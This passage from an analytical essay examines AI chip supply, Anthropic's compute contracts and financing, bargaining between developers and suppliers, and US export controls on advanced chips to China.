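Nvidia then has to ration its own products. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double the following year, but that it could supply enough for only about 70 per cent growth. If those forecasts were accurate, demand would exceed supply by about 18 per cent. Nvidia expected the shortage to last at least until early 2028. It also announced that Amazon would install another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028.

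Cahn noticed that Nvidia was sending scarce chips to newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that compete with Nvidia's largest customers. This gives Nvidia more buyers to turn to when a large customer asks for a discount. It can also help AI developers by giving them more companies to rent chips from.

### Designing a chip

Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and OpenAI's Jalapeño give their owners an alternative to Nvidia, but each requires a large investment before it saves money. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on designing an accelerator and adapting its software, and pays $15,000 for each finished chip. If the chip does as much work as a $35,000 Nvidia GPU, the developer recovers its investment after 50,000 chips. If it does half as much, the developer needs two for every GPU it replaces, saves only $5,000 each time, and has to buy 400,000 chips to break even. The extra electricity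 would raise that number.

A developer can also recover the cost of a custom chip by threatening to use it in place of Nvidia's GPUs. If Nvidia took 5 per cent off $20 billion of orders to keep the customer, the developer would save $1 billion without putting its chip into volume production. But Nvidia has little reason to give that discount while other customers are waiting for the same GPUs.

An analyst on Nvidia's August call asked why the company was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that many custom chips only run finished models for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's chips handle every stage of AI work and are available in every cloud. Huang had an obvious interest in making this argument, but a general-purpose GPU is easier to rent out or resell, which matters to anyone lending money against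 it. Few other companies would want OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, if OpenAI stopped using it.

A developer with its own accelerator still needs wafers and packaging, nearly always from TSMC, and memory from the same three companies that supply Nvidia. It may even get less computing power for a time if Nvidia has already reserved most of the memory.

### Using several kinds of chip

Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that the software that assigns work to each kind of chip took years of significant investment. Anthropic has arranged up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

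This software lets Anthropic credibly threaten to move some of its work if one supplier raises prices. The threat is weaker when every supplier is at full capacity, and a serious problem at TSMC could make all four kinds of chip scarce at once. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it relies on a handful of mainly East Asian companies for its processors and memory (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*).

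### Leasing chips without a cloud provider

Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners find the sites, secure the power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports that the rent on these five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

The bargaining example shows why this might save money. Through the cloud provider, the developer pays 70 and keeps 30, and the designer receives 50. If the developer deals directly with the designer and can run the data centre for 4, they have 96 to divide. That is 16 more than the 80 they receive in total through the cloud provider, so each side gains 8. The developer pays the designer 58 and spends 62 in all, saving 8. The saving disappears if running the data centre costs 20, the amount the cloud provider kept.

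When Anthropic leases chips directly, it takes on risks that a cloud provider would otherwise bear. Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases last five. If Anthropic needed less computing power when the leases ended, it could return the chips but might still have to pay for the electricity or find someone to take over the power contract.

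Other companies still have to buy the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described June reports of a roughly $36 billion debt deal, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect the senior lenders if the chips were worth less than expected when the lease ended.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

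In late October, press estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $475 billion to about $800 billion because they counted different contracts. Kahn estimated $475 billion for cloud purchases alone and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion included up to $150 billion for TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Downing put the TPU and GPU contracts at $800 billion.

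Anthropic's own total is higher than any of these. Its amended prospectus of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, and an amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the spending falls before the end of 2030. The 2 November total excluded the later TPU capacity, which would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

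AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or comes from contracts with termination rights. Anthropic cannot easily escape the remaining $680 billion or so. The table shows its four largest cloud contracts, with figures from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

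| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

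The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less. In return it gets capacity it could not count on finding at short notice. Buying computing power short-term can be expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter, which pushed the company into an operating loss. Its total compute bill rose by 77 per cent that quarter, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue rose by 47 per cent. Each dollar of compute brought in about $1.72 of revenue, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

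SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, offers more flexibility, but either side can end the agreement with three months' notice. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter. SpaceXAI also develops its own models, so Anthropic could lose a large part of its capacity to a competitor.

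Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Many can leave at short notice, and Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, so those contracts would cover only about 15 per cent of that bill even if customers paid the whole sum that year.

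At its third-quarter level, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than these payments. If its revenue were 50 per cent higher, the payments would take about 70 per cent of it. Anthropic also had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year. It is now offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of the risk to them.

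### Suppliers as lenders and shareholders

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also help finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. These investments give the suppliers little formal control. Amazon has agreed to own no more than 12 per cent of Anthropic and Google no more than 14.99 per cent, although each can waive its own limit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that its partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

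The funding conditions also give suppliers influence over Anthropic. Amazon provides its funding as Anthropic takes more of Amazon's capacity, so Anthropic has a reason to choose Amazon even if another provider is slightly cheaper. Google can delay part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need the money most.

Broadcom's support for Anthropic works like a loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on chips, so Anthropic never receives the money in cash. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a breach period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and settled the note five years later, it would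 owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

Nvidia supports developers on an even larger scale. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI companies and agreed to guarantee some of their financing. This may partly explain why custom chips have not produced obvious price cuts. A supplier that wants to keep a customer can offer it cheap finance instead of a discount, which gives other customers no lower price to demand. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on $100 billion of borrowing by 2 percentage points would save a developer $2 billion a year.

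In exchange for helping a developer secure a data center, Nvidia can limit which chips the developer uses there. OpenAI will use a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio where Nvidia has secured the land, power and buildings. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* puts Nvidia's credit support for the campus at up to $105 billion. OpenAI gets a site it might not have been able to finance alone, but the site will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, so OpenAI cannot install Jalapeño chips there.

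### Hold-up and the risk of falling demand

Suppose a company spends 80 on a data centre designed for one developer, which has informally agreed to pay 100. Once it is built, the next-best tenant would pay only 40. The developer can now offer 50, and the owner is better off accepting, even though it loses 30 on the project. Economists call this hold-up. An owner that expects it will not build without a binding contract, which is why suppliers insist on minimum payments.

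After a developer has spent years adapting its software to one kind of chip, the supplier can, when the contract expires, raise the price by as much as switching would cost the developer. Anthropic reduces this risk by using several kinds of chip. Its long contracts also help if they fix prices as well as minimum spending, but Anthropic has blacked out many of the prices in its published agreements.

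Cahn argued that large cloud companies were absorbing most of the risk that demand for AI would be lower than expected. They ordered chips early, signed long leases on data centres and funded AI developers, while customers could leave at any time. Since then, minimum payments have moved some of that risk to developers, and guarantees have moved some to chip designers.

If Anthropic's customers left, Anthropic would lose first, because it would still owe its minimum payments. If it ran out of money, the loss would pass to cloud providers, Broadcom and the lenders behind its chip leases. Nvidia and TSMC would both lose orders, and Nvidia would also lose money on its guarantees and its shares in developers. Nvidia expects developers that rely on its financial support to account for roughly a quarter of its business next year.

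Nvidia told investors that its risk is limited because it can move its chips to other customers. This reasoning holds if one developer fails while others are short of chips, but it is weak if overall demand for AI falls, because many companies would then be looking for new users for their chips at the same time.

### Whether large contracts shut out smaller developers

Suppliers will accept a promise to spend $110 billion only from a large company. Smaller developers therefore tend to buy what is left, often on shorter contracts at higher prices. Suppose smaller developers would use 40 units of computing power at the normal price, but larger ones have reserved so much that only 20 remain. If a 1 per cent price rise reduces demand by half a per cent, as in the earlier example of a shortage, the price has to rise fourfold to cut demand to 20 units.

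That result assumes that large developers use or keep everything they reserve. If they rented out their spare capacity whenever the price rose, smaller companies could still get it, though they would pay more and depend on a competitor. Long contracts can also increase total supply, because lenders will finance data centres they would otherwise consider too risky.

Nvidia's sales offer some evidence that chips are reaching a wider range of buyers. In the quarter to July, newer cloud companies, industrial customers and other businesses accounted for $40 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, and sales to them grew almost twice as fast as sales to the largest cloud providers. But these figures show who bought the chips rather than who uses them, and large AI developers also rent from newer cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, has contracts with Nscale and Lambda.

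Nvidia has also started guaranteeing some newer cloud companies a minimum income in return for a share of their revenue above that level. The cloud companies no longer have to promise all their capacity to one large tenant to get a loan, so they can rent more of it to small developers. This should help companies that run or adapt existing models. But training a new frontier model takes far more computing power in one place for months, and the current contracts probably make it harder for anyone to join the few companies that can do it.

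### Whether developers are gaining power

Suppliers' behaviour suggests that the largest developers have become valuable customers. Broadcom, Google and Amazon together offered Anthropic up to $77 billion of further financing in 2026, and accepted non-voting shares. Anthropic is also beginning to bypass cloud providers. It can run its models on four kinds of chip, and OpenAI has its own accelerator, so both companies can now threaten to leave Nvidia, which neither could have done five years ago.

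Prices suggest that AI developers' bargaining power is still limited. Futurum reports that suppliers had told customers to expect price increases of more than 15 per cent on some AI servers because of higher memory costs. Nvidia's price increases take effect early in 2027. It expects its gross margin to fall from 75 per cent to 72 or 73 per cent in its next financial year, but it attributes this to memory costs, not pressure from buyers. It has given some large customers more time to pay, and Tunguz (2026) calculates that the average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia said these terms went to companies with strong credit ratings, which would exclude most AI developers.

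Developers have therefore gained more influence over which accelerators they use and how they finance them than over how many chips are made. Custom accelerators and direct leases take profit from Nvidia and the cloud providers but barely affect TSMC's position. That would change only if Samsung, Intel or Terafab could make large accelerators competitively.

Developers should be able to bargain harder when supply catches up with demand, but Anthropic may have little left to bargain over. It has already promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft an average of about $34 billion a year, in contracts that last until at least 2033. If the price of computing power halves before then, Anthropic will still owe the same amount and, unless its contracts fix today's prices, will get twice as much computing power, whether or not its customers need it.

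## How export controls use the concentration of chipmaking

AI developers have little influence over how many chips the industry makes, but governments can decide who receives them. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, from Chinese companies. The policy depends on only a few companies making these chips and machines.

### Chokepoints and bottlenecks

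A chokepoint is an input that a company or state can deliberately withhold and that buyers cannot soon replace. Unlike a bottleneck, it need not be scarce. In the earlier example, packaging limited production, so an extra processor wafer was worth nothing, but a government could still have stopped production by blocking all processor wafers. Wafers were therefore a chokepoint but not a bottleneck. Electricity for American data centres can become a bottleneck, but China cannot use it as a chokepoint because it cannot cut off the supply.

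The economist Albert Hirschman described in 1945 how a large country could draw smaller ones into trade and then exploit their dependence. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that payments, data and components tend to pass through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and agencies that can give it orders.

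A state that controls a network's hub has two kinds of leverage. It can shut an adversary out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or it can learn from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012. Akimitsu also applies both ideas to the AI supply chain.

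Export controls let the US government both keep chips from a buyer, by refusing a licence, and learn who is renting computing power. For some sales since January 2026, it has required exporters to list the foreign companies that will use the chips remotely. Chip controls take effect more slowly than disconnecting a bank from SWIFT, which ends the bank's access that day, because accelerators keep working for years after an embargo. The controls therefore slow the growth of a country's computing power without removing what it already has.

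### How a US rule reaches Taiwan and the Netherlands

TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan and sells many of them to companies outside the United States. US export law still applies to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology or software.

TSMC's leading-edge fabs use equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers design their chips with American software, so the chips count as a direct product of US technology. If a chip also exceeds a performance limit, or is going to a named company or country, TSMC needs a US licence to ship it. A manufacturer that ignores the rule risks fines and, more seriously, the loss of the American parts, software and maintenance that its fabs need to keep running.

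The United States used this power against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, in 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, although Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC's revenue in US dollars still rose by about 31 per cent in 2020, because other customers wanted the capacity.

ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source from a plant in San Diego, so the United States could use a similar legal argument against the Dutch company. The United States has mostly relied on persuasion instead. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced non-EUV machines, and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment. When the United States added new foreign direct product rules for equipment in December 2024, it exempted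 both countries because they had controls of their own. The exemption gives them a reason to keep those controls, since the United States could apply the rules to them if they stopped cooperating.

### Chips, machines and rented computing power

Controls on chips have the fastest effect, because they reduce the number of accelerators that Chinese companies can install this year. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer, because a Chinese fab can keep using the machines it already owns, although it will struggle to expand or reach a newer node. The two controls support each other, since a ban on chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes and a ban on machines makes those substitutes harder to produce.

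Controls on shipping hardware to China don't stop a Chinese company from renting Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and using them over the internet. No chip enters China, and the data centre's owner may be neither Chinese nor American. Controls on remote use are meant to close this gap by regulating the data centre's customers as well as its location.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

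The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces US export controls on chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes the first set, which covered chips, chipmaking and supercomputers and expanded the foreign direct product rule. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its GPUs with connections between chips slow enough to stay within the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to cover them. A companion rule extended licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

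| Date | Main change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800; equipment controls reach more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; two new foreign direct product rules; 140 more companies and other bodies on the restricted list |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets licence requirements for chips worldwide; foundries have to check their customers more closely |
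| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS will consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The December 2024 entry combines the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) with a second rule covered in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the rules that followed in quick succession in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS dropped enforcement of the most ambitious of these, the AI diffusion rule, on 13 May 2025,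 two days before companies had to comply.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell the H20, a chip designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. By August it had agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 the administration made it possible for Nvidia to sell China a much better chip, the H200.

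The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for those sales. The exporter has to certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's shipments to American users. The chips travel through the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

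Another condition is that making chips for China must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. That is hard to satisfy in a shortage. TSMC makes the H200's processor on its 5 nm family of processes. Accelerator orders had filled that capacity by the second quarter of 2026, so a new wafer for China would probably have displaced another customer's. Chips that Nvidia already had in stock would not raise this problem.

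The limit in the January rule uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

Nvidia has stopped selling licensed chips of the H200 generation to China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, puts these sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company would ship no more of these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, as Caixin reported in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

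### The rule on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade the rules on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). US government texts now use "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence".

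"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which together have about 2.7 times the threshold performance. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect serious training runs, but a company that only adapts an existing model could often stay below it.

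The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites. That might be enough to serve customers, but to train one large model across the sites, the company would have to link them so that they share work, and they would then count as one under the limit.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this licence requirement.

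The important change for foundries is how they must treat a chip designer they do not know well. They have to presume that the designer's advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

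In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that chips for Chinese companies' operations abroad had needed licences all along. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress wants stricter export controls. The House has passed a bill extending export law to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Three other bills have been added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips after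 sale, and the Match Act aims to bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines closer to American ones. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported on 8 December that all three were in the House's text and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

### Whether China can replace what it cannot buy

The controls will hold China back if few companies make the chips and machines, China cannot replace them, allied governments and companies apply the rules, and progress in AI depends on the chips. The first condition is almost certainly met, since TSMC has about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at 5 nm and below, and only ASML sells EUV machines.

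SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes chips for Huawei, which designs China's best-known accelerators, the Ascend series. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns by splitting them across several exposures on older machines. In 2023 SMIC used this method to make a 7 nm-class phone processor for Huawei that surprised many American officials. TechInsights found in December 2025 that SMIC's newest process, N+3, improved on its 7 nm process but packed transistors much less densely than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm processes.

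The table gives estimates of China's progress from the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg, Reuters and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. Some of the figures are plans, and Chinese production may have changed since.

| Measure | Estimate | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of SMIC's 5 nm and 7 nm products | 40–50% above TSMC's | February 2024, *Financial Times* |
| Yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C | About 40%, up from 20% a year earlier | February 2025, *Financial Times* |
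| Ascend output in 2025 | No more than 200,000 chips | June 2025, Kessler |
| Ascend output in 2026 | Up to 1.6 million processor dies planned | September 2025, Bloomberg |
| Chinese EUV machine | Prototype produces EUV light but no working chips; target of 2028 | December 2025, Reuters |

The *Financial Times* also reported in 2024 that SMIC's yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the price difference applied to wafers, each working chip would have cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. But processor wafers account for only 3 to 4 per cent of the estimated $35,000 price of a B200. Multiplying their cost by 4.5 would raise it to about $4,000 to $6,100, which a Chinese buyer with no access to Nvidia could easily pay.

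The controls do more damage by limiting the number of chips. An Ascend 910C contains two processor dies, so the 1.6 million dies planned for the year would make about 800,000 accelerators. Each has about a third of a B200's raw performance, so together they would match about 280,000 B200s. Amazon alone plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 accelerators, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system but used nearly four times the electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries because it builds power plants quickly. But the system also needs over five times as many accelerators, which China is short of.

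Memory supply may limit Huawei's output more than SMIC's production does. US rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024, and SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM had become the main constraint on Ascend production. Huawei has announced its own HBM, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is also developing it. A Chinese EUV machine would not help much if there were no memory for the finished processors.

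Reuters' sources thought 2030 was a more realistic date than 2028 for the Chinese EUV machine to produce chips. Even then, China would have to make the machine run reliably in a fab and build many more of them. The second premise is therefore sound at the leading edge for the next few years, but much weaker for 7 nm chips that a state is willing to subsidise.

### Whether the rules stop the chips

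Allied governments have largely cooperated, but companies have made serious mistakes. In 2024 investigators discovered that processor dies TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ended up in Huawei's accelerators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies this way. That is more than Huawei's planned output for all of 2026. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government, and the episode led to the rules that require foundries to check unfamiliar designers.

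Others smuggle finished accelerators. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Tang also reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

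*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume it is possible to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice diversion through third countries, and prevent access through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. A concentrated industry makes the first sale easy to control, but TSMC cannot see where an accelerator is two resales later. The November rule shifts part of the checking to data centres, which far outnumber foundries.

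### Whether Chinese AI depends on the chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Critics take this small gap as evidence that the controls have failed.

But Chinese developers have always had some American chips. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia first sold them, and others have used smuggled or rented GPUs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The seven-month gap measures the effect of leaky controls, so it is weak evidence of what a tight embargo would do.

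A simple model shows how a shortage of computing power could turn into delay. Better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Let h be the time they take to halve it, and R the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's. If both have access to the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's level after a delay of:

delay = h × log₂(R)

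Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be 16 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 27 months behind. If methods improved twice as fast, those delays would halve. The follower never catches up while the ratio between their computing power stays the same, because the leader is improving too.

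At h = 8, a seven-month delay corresponds to only 1.8 times as much computing power, but the American advantage in total capacity is probably much larger. Chinese developers may be making up some of the difference by using better methods, learning from the outputs of American models, or concentrating their chips on a few large training runs. The calculation also leaves out the computing power a company needs to serve customers and test new ideas. A country can have an excellent model but lack the capacity to offer it to as many people as an American company can.

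So this premise is only partly true. Developers with fewer chips make slower progress, but they can make up for some of the shortage, and nobody has yet measured how much.

### What the controls do to profits and concentration

The loss of Chinese sales has cost Nvidia little during the shortage. The $2.4 billion of H200 and similar chips was about 2 per cent of its revenue in the same quarter. Huang has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year, equal to roughly 11 per cent of Nvidia's sales at their latest rate. The loss would matter much more if Nvidia had chips to spare.

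China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 26 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2024, as Chinese fabs bought the older machines that export controls still allowed. Some of these purchases were stockpiling, so the controls increased ASML's sales before reducing them.

SMIC gets customers it could not have won in open competition, because Chinese chip designers that TSMC will not serve have few other places to go and Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic accelerators. This protection has not yet made SMIC highly profitable. In 2024 it spent about $7.3 billion on plants and equipment, over 90 per cent of its revenue, and its gross margin was less than a third of TSMC's. However, the extra orders give SMIC production experience, which is how foundries learn to improve their yields.

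The worldwide HHI can be misleading because export controls can lower it by adding a supplier without giving any customer more choice. Suppose TSMC makes 95 of every 100 advanced wafers and Samsung makes five, which gives an HHI of 9,050. If controls then move ten wafers of Chinese orders from TSMC to SMIC, the worldwide HHI falls to 7,350. But Chinese customers can now buy only from SMIC, so the HHI for them is 10,000, while everyone else still has TSMC and Samsung, with an HHI of about 8,950.

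In the long run, the controls could end the dependence on foreign chips and machines that they exploit. Suppose a domestic chip industry would cost China $100 billion more than buying chips abroad, and a cut-off without one would cost it $400 billion. Building the industry makes sense only if China puts the chance of a cut-off above 25 per cent. Before 2019, Chinese companies could reasonably put it lower, and many preferred to buy the best foreign chips and machines. After seven years of expanding controls, hardly any Chinese planner would still put the chance below 25 per cent.

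Lifting the controls would not necessarily restore China's old dependence on foreign chips. By 2015, China had announced large plans for domestic chipmaking, and Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even when the United States was willing to allow its sale. Easing controls now might give Chinese AI developers better chips while the state kept funding SMIC.

### China's chokepoints

China has its own chokepoints in minerals. In August 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its controls on memory and equipment, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China required licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many other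 components.

In October 2025 China adopted a version of the American method, in effect claiming a say in what TSMC and ASML could sell. It announced that foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. It would review applications connected with chips at 14 nm and below case by case.

China then suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies owned by those on its lists, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The episode probably shows that mineral controls can win concessions. Tang still called the truce "fragile" in November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new data-centre rule, according to EconoTimes' *China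 Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Escaping dependence on another country's minerals costs less than escaping dependence on its chipmaking. Akimitsu notes that gallium has no deposits of its own and is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so any country with an aluminium industry could in principle extract it. The world produces roughly 760 tonnes a year. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, that would be worth $760 million, less than 2 per cent of TSMC's revenue in one quarter. A government could pay for spare capacity with a small part of its chip subsidies. The capacity would still take several years to build, and in the meantime a shortage of a few kilograms could delay equipment worth far more. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce US output by $3.4 billion, mostly in industries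 that use the metals.

### The case for and against the controls

The US government justifies the controls on security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that models trained with large amounts of computing power can help a military or intelligence service develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers that would lose access to the chips. He argued in January 2025 that controls could determine whether China gets the millions of chips needed to match the United States in very powerful AI. He thought an early lead might then become permanent because AI could speed up its own development.

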